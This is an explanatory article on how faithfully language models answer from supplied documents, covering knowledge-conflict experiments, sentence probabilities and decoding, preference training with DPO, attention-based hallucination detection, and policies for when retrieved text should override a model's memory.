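# Keeping language model answers faithful to supplied text: sentence-level scoring and self-generated training data

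## What it means for an answer to be faithful to supplied text

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is and adding one. Training on a very large body of writing stores a good deal of information in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the model can answer many questions from this *parametric knowledge* alone. Parametric knowledge doesn't help with questions about a particular patient's file or a contract signed last week, so developers put the relevant documents into the model's input with the question and ask for an answer based on them. When a search system fetches the documents, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An answer is *faithful* to the supplied text if that text supports every statement in the answer.

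In *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, Stolfo (2024) divides a retrieval-augmented system into three steps. A retriever takes the question and returns a fixed number of documents. The system then joins the documents and the question into a single prompt. The model takes this prompt and produces an answer, sentence by sentence.

Even good documents do not guarantee a supported answer, because nothing in the last step requires the model to follow them. The documents change which words are likely to come next, often strongly, but the model's weights also affect every word, and the two can favor different answers (researchers call this a knowledge conflict). For two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Stolfo skipped the search step and supplied exactly the documents from which the answer follows. A separate model then judged whether each sentence had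 support. A substantial share of sentences did not, even in responses that contained the right answer. For Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, about 25% of the outputs containing a correct answer lacked support. The test was lenient, since a sentence also passed if Stolfo could find support for it in the model's training data. However, human annotators agreed with the judging model in only 82% of the cases they checked.

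Those models are old. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger ones, giving them a document and an instruction to use nothing else. A response passed if the document supported every informative claim in it and the response addressed the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 74.2%; GPT-5 reached 69.6% and GPT-4.1 only 45.6%. These scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often the best ones fail, because the two language models that served as judges were strict. On a test set with human ratings, they rejected about 17% and 27% of the responses that people had accepted, so a model that never strayed from its document might have scored only about 78%.

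### Faithful and true

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models to keep to their input, uses a medical record to illustrate the difference between faithfulness and truth. The record describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough who is diagnosed with pneumonia and treated with "antibiotics". One possible summary matches the record except that it gives the treatment as amoxicillin, which the record does not specify.

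Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that doctors commonly prescribe for pneumonia, so the summary is plausible. Duong and colleagues class it as factual but unfaithful, because the drug's name is not in the record. The label "factual" is debatable, since the man may have received a different antibiotic and nobody can tell from the record. A doctor who relies on the summary would therefore mistake a good guess for an entry in the file.

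An answer can be faithful to the supplied text and still be false. If a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis in a patient's record, a faithful summary of that record repeats the mistake. A true answer can also be unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on whether the text supports the answer.

An answer can depart from its text by contradicting it or by adding to it. Duong and colleagues include a summary that describes the patient as a 21-year-old woman with a migraine, which contradicts the record. The amoxicillin summary adds a detail that is not in the record but does not contradict it. Contradictions are usually called *intrinsic* and additions *extrinsic*, and the word "hallucination" is used loosely for both.

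The main difficulty in measuring faithfulness is that some additions to the supplied text are harmless. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, use a collection of 750 machine-written summaries in which human annotators separated "unwanted" content from "benign" content, which the article lacks but world knowledge supports. When Tamber and colleagues asked an automatic judge for a yes or no, it accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries and rejected 34. They left benign cases out of their main comparison of detection methods as too ambiguous. Under the strict definition, these cases are not ambiguous, because any addition is unfaithful even if it is correct. Duong and colleagues applied this definition by requiring their human raters to prefer a description that stuck to the table over one with extra details, even if those details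 were right.

A model can meet a strict standard of faithfulness by saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it can reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, which the supplied report surely supports. Cheng and colleagues count such replies as failures, and any measure of faithfulness needs a companion measure of whether the answer is useful.

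### The probability of a sentence

Several methods for improving faithfulness use the probability that a model assigns to a sentence, so it helps to see where that number comes from. Models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each step the network computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

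$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. To get the probability of a complete sentence, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input (question and documents), $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the sentence, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Products of many numbers below one quickly become tiny, so in practice people add logarithms instead:

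$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out that comparing outputs by total log-probability favours short ones, because the logarithm of a number below one is negative and every extra token therefore lowers the total. For example, a five-token sentence in which every token has probability 0.5 has a total of about −3.5, while a ten-token sentence in which every token has probability 0.6 has a total of about −5.1. The longer sentence scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable.

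The common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the average log-probability per token. In the example it is −0.51 for the longer sentence and −0.69 for the shorter, so the longer one now scores higher. Some systems instead divide by $n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ somewhat below one, to correct less strongly for length. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, calls length normalisation a heuristic that reduces the bias towards short outputs without fully solving the problems it causes.

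None of these numbers measures truth. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, high probability means "typical, not correct". For example, "amoxicillin" is very typical after "pneumonia", whether or not it is correct.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding rule uses them to choose the text. *Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token at every step. It is fast and gives the same output every time, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose an answer can open with "He" (probability 0.6) or "The" (0.4), and the most probable next token has probability 0.3 after "He" and 0.9 after "The". Greedy decoding picks "He", which gives a two-token opening with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The most probable opening that starts with "The" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

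*Beam search* reduces this risk. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called the beam width. At each step it extends every partial answer by each possible token, ranks the results by log-probability, and keeps only the best. With a width of two, it keeps both "He" and "The" at the first step, and the better opening ranks higher at the second. Beam search may still miss the most likely answer overall, because it may discard the right beginning early.

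Chat systems mostly draw the next token at random from among the likelier ones. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026 because it makes open-ended text short, bland and repetitive, but rates it as excellent where the input largely determines the output, as in translation or summarization. Answering from a supplied document is arguably closer to those tasks. Stolfo compared decoding methods on one model, Pythia 12B, counting an answer only if a given fraction of its sentences had support. As the required fraction rose, the accuracy of random sampling dropped quickly, while that of beam search barely changed. The comparison covers only one fairly weak model and one set of questions, but it gives a reason to consider beam search.

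### Training on target answers and on pairs

The simplest way to change how a model answers is *supervised fine-tuning*. Someone collects inputs and a good answer for each, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each good answer, token by token. In the medical record example, the good answer would be the summary that ends in "antibiotics".

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only what to write. It never presents the amoxicillin summary as something to avoid, and the two summaries are nearly identical. A *preference pair* gives the model a worse output to compare with the better one. It has one input and two outputs, with a label marking which output is better. The label can come from a person, another model, or how someone constructed the pair.

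Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced what is now a standard way of training on such pairs. The older approach had two stages. Developers first trained a separate *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the best possible solution to that problem, one can write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the input. Both outputs in a pair have the same input, so in a comparison that term cancels. No reward model is necessary, and what remains is a single loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

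$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far the log-probabilities of the better and the worse output have moved away from those of a fixed reference model:

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

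The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the better output (the "winner") and $y_l$ the worse one (the "loser").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to output $y$ given $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training.
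- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs in the training data.

At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and some training raises the log-probability of the better output by 1 and lowers that of the worse output by 2, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.3 and the loss falls to about 0.55.

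Rafailov and colleagues also work out what each training step does. It raises the probability of the better output and lowers that of the worse one, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. They found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so the better output need not become more probable in absolute terms. If its log-probability fell by 1 and that of the worse output fell by 4, the loss would again be 0.55.

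The two medical summaries isolate the error unusually well. They are identical up to the drug, so the tokens before it contribute equally to $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ and cancel. The training signal therefore comes entirely from the choice between "antibiotics" and "amoxicillin", which is where the error is.

### One verdict on a long answer

A longer answer can mix supported and unsupported claims. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is asked when Apple made the first iPhone and given passages with the announcement and release dates. The model first gives the release date, which the passages support, but then calls the phone revolutionary and a game-changer for the industry, which they do not. Under the rule that Cheng and colleagues apply, a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark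 but poor for training a model.

When one sentence in a five-sentence answer is unsupported, labeling the whole answer "unfaithful" doesn't identify which one. The same label covers all 31 combinations in which at least one of the five sentences lacks support. If this answer becomes the worse half of a preference pair, the loss uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over every token, so training pushes down the four supported sentences along with the unsupported one. The better half is usually a separately written answer with different wording, order and length, so little cancels between the two, and the model gets no indication of which difference led to the label. An answer with five invented sentences would also be labeled "unfaithful", so the label can't be used to rank these two answers and form a preference pair.

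Li and colleagues describe the result as a "limited supervision signal" and propose treating each sentence as a separate training example. Whole answers still provide some signal. With enough pairs, unsupported sentences should appear in losing answers more often than supported ones do, and accidental differences should roughly average out. But this requires a great many pairs and reliable judgments of long answers, which are harder to get than reliable judgments of single sentences.

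## Why models depart from the text they are given

An unsupported sentence can get into an answer in at least two ways. The model may repeat what it has stored when the supplied text disagrees, or the answer may drift as it gets longer, until its later sentences depend more on the model's own earlier words than on the document. Researchers have studied knowledge conflicts far more than drift, partly because conflicts are easy to create. They can change a name in a passage, ask about it, and check which name the model gives.

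### Swapped names and rewritten passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced that answer throughout the passage with another, usually of the same type. One example asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. When the passage was changed to say that the country declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, the model still answered "Germany".

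They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed a *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that give the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes the many responses that matched neither.

Most of the tests used T5, an early Google language model, fine-tuned to answer questions from a single passage. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training data and 1.5% on questions whose answers had never appeared there. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to 50% or more at 11 billion. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes these results as models keeping the stored answer about 47% of the time, but a single average doesn't show how much the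 result depends on the model and on what it has seen before.

T5 also ignored altered passages more often when it had been trained on passages that were less relevant. Training on passages that always contained the answer nearly removed the problem. This makes sense, because training rewards a model for answering without the document when the document often lacks the answer.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a result that looks like the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first asked each model a question with no document and recorded its answer and the background it gave. They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer, and used an entailment checker to confirm that the passage did support it. They dropped questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own background text. Finally, the model chose between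 its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". When shown only the new passage, ChatGPT picked the new answer about 96% of the time on questions about well-defined entities, excluding the few "uncertain" replies. Across eight models, the figure ranged from about 84% to 98%.

Newer models don't fully explain the gap between 47% and 96%. When Xie and colleagues tested the same models with name-swapped text, the models often kept their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. One altered sentence called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Swapping a name leaves in place the surrounding details that point to the old answer, whereas a passage written from scratch doesn't contain them.

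The usual explanation, coherence, is probably right, but the term may cover several different things, because a passage written from scratch also tends to state the new claim more explicitly and give reasons for it. Length and detail mattered when Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT one passage supporting its stored answer and another supporting a new one. ChatGPT chose the new answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were complete, but only 18.8% when they cut the passage for the new answer down to the bare answer. Cutting the passage for the stored answer in the same way made almost no difference.

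Models have more trouble when the supplied documents conflict with each other. GPT-4 kept its stored answer 8.9% of the time when all the evidence opposed it, and 65.4% of the time when there was one passage on each side. For some models, the order of the passages strongly affected the answer. Llama 2 7B gave its stored answer in 33.3% of cases when the passage supporting it came first and in 82.8% when it came last. Search systems sometimes return documents that disagree, and these results suggest that a model's choice between them can have little to do with their merits.

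### One false sentence, with and without a prior answer

Jeripity Venkata attributes the contradictory findings to researchers comparing different situations. A model may receive only one document, it may receive a document that contradicts an answer it has already given, or the instruction may name the source to use. Naming the source changed the results more than anything else in the study. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, ran the simple experiments alone and personally paid for the roughly 10,000 model calls.

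Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, which records how many people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. He split them into three equal groups by popularity and wrote one false sentence for each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Five models answered each question under several conditions. In the simplest, the false sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model first answered with no document, then received a second message that stated that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

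With the false sentence alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. After the model had answered for itself, the figures were 85.1% for Claude, 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 96.0% for Gemini. Most of the drop came from well-known subjects, as the shares of false answers reported by Jeripity Venkata show:

| Model | False sentence alone: obscure subjects | False sentence alone: popular subjects | After the model's own answer: obscure subjects | After the model's own answer: popular subjects |
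|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

DeepSeek kept its own answer less often than its low figures suggest, because about a quarter of its responses in the two-message condition gave neither answer. Llama is the only model for which popularity made a large difference even when the false sentence stood alone. Some of its refusals were reasonable. For example, in one false sentence, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

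It matters that the model actually gave the earlier answer. When Jeripity Venkata instead put everything into one message that began by telling the model what it had said, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. However, the two-message version also includes an explicit warning that sources disagree, which the plain version lacks, so the warning may account for some of the drop.

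A larger problem with reading these numbers as a contest between document and memory is that, for many questions, the models had no firm knowledge to override. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. A model that can't name the director of an obscure film without the document has little basis for rejecting the name the document gives. In the version with everything in one message, Llama followed the false sentence in 83.0% of the cases where its answer without the document had been wrong and 56.6% of those where it had been right. The paper also contains at least one error. Its discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for popular subjects in the two-message condition as 94.6%, which is the table's figure for obscure ones. The effects are large enough that this error doesn't change the basic findings, but they come from one set of questions,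 mostly about films, books and other creative works, and from one wording per condition.

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that supplied text was less likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time, or that people dispute, than about facts that never change. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but nearly all the facts in that sample were stable. If Augenstein's result holds generally, retrieval is less effective for facts that change, which are the ones for which people most need a current document.

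### How much the wording matters

In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller published *Memory vs. Context?*, a much broader replication of an earlier study of world capitals. They tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3 32B, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The prompts covered 47,299 combinations of country and false capital, as well as five other kinds of fact.

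Larger models gave the stored answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found for T5. The correlation between size and the rate of stored answers was 0.53 across all models and facts. Part of the reason is that small models store fewer facts. The smaller Pythia models (a family built for research) could not name the author of any book in the test without help, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no stored answer to override.

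Training models to be assistants after the initial training phase did not consistently make them keep closer to their input. It lowered the rate of stored answers by 12.7 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3.

Changing the phrasing of the prompt produced the most striking result. Qwen3 14B never gave the stored capital in the question-and-answer format above. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, it gave the stored capital 95% of the time, even though the false statement was the same. Perhaps "of course" tends to come before things that everyone knows, and the model continues accordingly. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all models raw text without the formatting that chat systems normally add, so the exact numbers don't carry over to ordinary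 use. Still, a 95-point difference within one model makes it hard to rely on any single figure for how often models follow the text, including the 99.1% for Claude.

They also tested coherence directly by replacing the one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models then followed the text more often, by between 1 and 57 points, which supports the coherence explanation for the gap between Longpre and Xie. However, some of the Pythia models responded almost as strongly to unrelated text. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of text-following answers from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-weight version, but the same insertion lowered the share in many Qwen3 and Ministral models. Stating the false capital twice brought the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. A fluent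 passage also repeats its claim in some form, so part of the apparent effect of coherence may come from repetition.

### ConFiQA, and why its scores are so low

Results on a benchmark from late 2024 are much worse than the 2026 figures. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built ConFiQA to test whether models answer from passages that contradict well-known facts. They used the most visited Wikipedia pages, so that the models would have strong prior knowledge of the subjects, and collected about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject that included the true fact. A program then replaced the true object, its aliases and related word forms with a false object of the same type.

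The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions. In one set, each question depends on a single altered fact. For example, the passage puts Kyiv in South America, and the question is which continent Kyiv is on. The other two sets require chains of two to four facts, with one fact altered in one set and every fact altered in the other. One example with every fact altered concerns Bobby Moore, who captained England's 1966 World Cup team. The passage calls Moore a "renowned American former footballer" who helped the American national team win the 1966 World Cup, and says that President Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country of citizenship. "Željko Komšić" counts as the faithful answer and "Charles III" as the stored answer.

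GPT-4o gave the text's answer to 12.1% of the single-fact questions and the stored answer to 56.7%. On the set with the Bobby Moore question it gave the text's answer only 1.6% of the time. Older and smaller models did better: GPT-4 reached 32.6% on single facts and Llama 2 7B 61.5%. Bi and colleagues concluded that faithfulness tends to fall as models become larger and better trained, though they asked for more experiments to confirm it. (They also built a training method on this data, with large gains on the benchmark.)

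GPT-4o followed a false passage 12% of the time, while GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence 98% of the time. A change between model generations could explain the gap, but the studies by Bi and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata have no model in common, and the trend within ConFiQA was in the opposite direction, so newer models would have had to reverse it completely.

The best-supported explanation is a difference in the passages. ConFiQA swaps names, which leaves many traces of the original text. In the South American version, Kyiv is still the capital of Ukraine. A passage that names Dan Romer as the composer of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* later praises "Williams' music", which gives at least some support to the answer "John Williams". Jeripity Venkata's false sentences have no surrounding text to contradict them. Xie and colleagues showed that this kind of difference can change a single model's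 answers, but nobody can say from these studies how many of the 86 points it accounts for.

Scoring also contributes to the gap. Bi and colleagues did not count a response as faithful if it also mentioned the original answer or contained a negation. A model that wrote "The passage says South America, but Kyiv is in Europe" would fail, even though it had reported the passage correctly and warned the reader about the error. About 31% of GPT-4o's single-fact responses were counted neither as faithful nor as stored answers. Even if all of these were faithful, the score would rise only to about 43%, so they can't explain most of the gap. Some of the responses counted as stored answers may also have reported the passage first, and the published rates don't separate these from flat contradictions. Jeripity Venkata looked for matching names in the response and does not describe excluding responses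 that mention both answers.

The remaining factor is the prompt, whose effect could be large or small, given how much a few words changed the results of Fouilhé and colleagues. The 12.1% is best read as measuring how GPT-4o handled visibly doctored passages under a strict rule, not how often it ignored documents in ordinary work.

Augenstein describes a dataset of claims paired with documents that people might really retrieve, and reports that knowledge conflicts were rare in it. Models also rejected these documents less often than artificial ones. Conflict experiments are useful because they show clearly which source an answer came from, but they probably overstate how much of the hallucination in deployed systems comes from conflicts. Much of it must come from sentences that go beyond the document without contradicting anything.

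### Drift in long answers

When a model writes the fifth sentence of an answer, it works from the input and the four sentences it has already written. It processes both through components called *attention heads*. At each step, every head assigns a weight to each earlier token, and each head's weights add up to one. The larger a token's weight, the more it contributes to that head's output.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this into a measure. Suppose the supplied text has $N$ tokens and the model has written $t-1$ tokens so far. For one head, let $\alpha_i$ be the weight on token $i$. The average weights on the supplied text and on the new tokens are

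$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

and the *lookback ratio* is

$$LR = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

A ratio near one means that the head gives much more attention per token to the supplied text than to the answer so far, and a ratio near zero means the reverse. Because the ratio compares averages per token, it differs from the document's share of total attention. For example, if a head puts 80% of its attention on a 1,000-token document and 20% on a 100-token answer, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.002, and the ratio is about 0.29. If the answer grows to 400 tokens and the split stays the same, the ratio rises to about 0.62. Ratios from early and late in an answer can therefore differ even when the head divides its attention in the same way.

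The measure is based on the idea that a model is more likely to make things up when it attends less to the supplied text. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, similarly describes a token as more likely to be a hallucination if the model attends mainly to earlier response tokens while writing it. To test this idea, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported stretches, and its marks agreed with human judgment in 97% of a small sample of summaries. Only about half of the 1,000 summaries were free of errors. Chuang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 attention heads, averaged over each stretch of text.

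After training on the question answers, the classifier scored 85.3 at separating supported from unsupported stretches in the news summaries. The score is the chance, in percent, that a random supported stretch ranks above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 50. A classifier that used the model's full internal state at its best layer did slightly worse (83.6). But the 85.3 result required the start and end of each stretch to be marked in advance. On fixed windows of eight tokens, which is closer to real use, the score fell to 66.1.

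So attention to the document helps predict whether the document supports what the model writes, at least in a 2023 model. But the classifier learns a separate weight for each head, so its success doesn't mean that a low ratio is a bad sign in every head. It also doesn't show that attending less to the document causes errors. A model might attend less because the document contains nothing it can use for its next sentence.

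*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) tests whether support declines along an answer by scoring summaries section by section. In short summaries, faithfulness fell towards the end for all the models tested except Mistral. The decline was about as steep with 1,000 tokens of input as with 8,000, which suggests that document length doesn't cause it. But when Llama 3.1 8B summarised 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, faithfulness in the last parts fell further as the summaries got longer, and the score near the end of 45-sentence summaries dropped below 0.6.

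This fits the idea that a model increasingly builds on its own output, including its mistakes. The model may also simply run out of main points to report. The first sentences of a summary cover the document's main points, and a model that has to keep writing must fill the rest with something else. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summarization errors, offers some evidence for this second explanation. Some models hallucinated more on short passages than on long ones, and the inspected examples often contained extra information that wasn't in the source. However, the benchmark has few passages above 400 words, and the effect of summary length was hard to study because summary length varies by model.

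Better training or decoding should help if models lose track of the document, but if they run out of material, the simplest fix is to let them stop.

### What happens inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token's position separately. It may be too simple to say that the heads bring in information from the document and the feed-forward parts supply stored facts.

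Jeripity Venkata summarizes work by Sun and colleagues on a detection method called ReDeEP, which traced hallucinations in retrieval systems to two faults. In hallucinated passages, the attention heads that normally copy information from the supplied text into the answer attend to the right place but fail to carry the information through. The feed-forward layers also add too much stored knowledge, which overwrites what came from the document. According to Jeripity Venkata, Sun and colleagues confirmed both faults with causal tests. If so, a high lookback ratio doesn't guarantee that the supplied text supports a sentence, because a head can attend to the document without its content reaching the answer.

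The division between heads and feed-forward parts is only approximate. Augenstein reports experiments in which removing most of the feed-forward neurons under study barely changed a model's predictions, and suggests that attention weights may also hold a good deal of knowledge. Jin and colleagues, whose work Jeripity Venkata also describes, found some heads that mainly recall stored facts ("memory heads") and others that mainly bring in the supplied text ("context heads"), though a single head can do some of both.

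Fouilhé and colleagues looked at where in the network the choice between the two sources becomes visible. They converted the network's internal state after each layer directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compared the probability of the true capital with that of the false one. In all the model families they studied, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. The early layers may still play a part, because a preference could exist there in a form that this conversion doesn't reveal.

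A 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong, which Fouilhé and colleagues discuss, suggests that developers can't reliably make a model more faithful by strengthening its context heads and weakening its memory heads. The same head could switch from promoting the supplied text to promoting the stored answer when the degree of conflict between them changed slightly, and the effect of adjusting several heads together was not simply the sum of their separate effects.

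## Deciding when the supplied text should prevail

Before collecting any training data, developers have to decide whether their model should always follow the supplied text, because an answer that is right under one policy can be wrong under another. Under a *text-only* policy, every statement must come from the supplied text, and the model declines if the text doesn't contain an answer. Under a *weighing* policy, the model uses both the text and what it learned in training, and gives the answer most likely to be true.

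Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked models for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, when doctors use it to treat agitation in adults. Their medical reference gives 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. The two policies call for these answers:

| Supplied text | Text-only policy | Weighing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 30 mg (right) | 30 mg | 30 mg, because a medical reference is more reliable than the model's memory |
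| Gives 300 mg (wrong) | 300 mg | Reject 300 mg and warn that the page probably contains an error |
| Gives no dose | Decline | Decline, or give 20 mg and state that it doesn't come from the documents |
| One page gives 30 mg, another 45 mg | Report both figures and their sources | Report both and state which is more likely to be right |

In the last case, a model could pick 45 mg and still have a page to support it. A text-only policy must therefore also require answers to reflect all the relevant text.

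Letting a model weigh the text against its memory has its own risks. If the text gives no dose, the model's answer of 20 mg is wrong. When Wu and colleagues changed the dose on the page to 300 mg, GPT-4o rejected it and answered 20 mg, but when they changed it to 45 mg, GPT-4o accepted it. The model's memory was close enough to the correct dose to catch the tenfold error, but not the smaller one.

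### What each policy costs

The best argument for the text-only policy is that documents often contain information the model can't have stored. On questions about news from March 2024, GPT-4o answered 8.8% correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. The same applies to a hospital's internal protocol or last week's price list, where outdated memory can only do harm. Text-only answers are also easier to trace. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) require a citation after each statement so that readers can check it. They adopt the text-only policy but accept that many applications also need stored knowledge.

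A model that defers to the supplied text repeats errors it could have caught. In May 2024, Google's search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article.

People can also plant false pages deliberately. In the hardest setting of *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence reduced models' accuracy at recognizing misinformation by 43.8% to 82.5% relative to their original accuracy. The study used 800 cases in which GPT-5 recognized a claim as misinformation but misjudged it after seeing the fabricated evidence. An instruction to answer only from the supplied text would presumably make this worse, since the model would not be allowed to object.

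The 2024 models in ClashEval erred mostly by following incorrect text. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time, while Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

Wu and colleagues reduced the first error by comparing the average token probabilities of the answers written with and without the document, after adjusting for their different typical ranges. Among cases where at least one source was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, GPT-4o also wrongly kept its own answer more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

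### How often the documents are right

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed policy is best everywhere, because the right one depends on how reliable the documents are. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question the same and changes only the supplied facts, which are right, missing, wrong, or right and wrong side by side. A system's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. If a share $\pi$ of the documents that give an answer are right, a fixed policy scores

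$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when all of them are right and $S(0)$ its score when all of them are wrong.

With the model Qwen3.5, methods that follow the text scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Assuming typical scores of 70 and −65, such a method scores about 63 if 95% of the documents are right and 2.5 if only half are. From memory alone, the model was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%, a score of about −1 whatever the documents contain. Following the text therefore beats ignoring it as long as at least roughly half the documents are right.

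That strongly supports the text-only policy in any well-kept collection, at least for questions where the model's memory is this poor. But the score penalizes a wrong answer no more than it rewards a right one, which is inappropriate for questions about drug doses.

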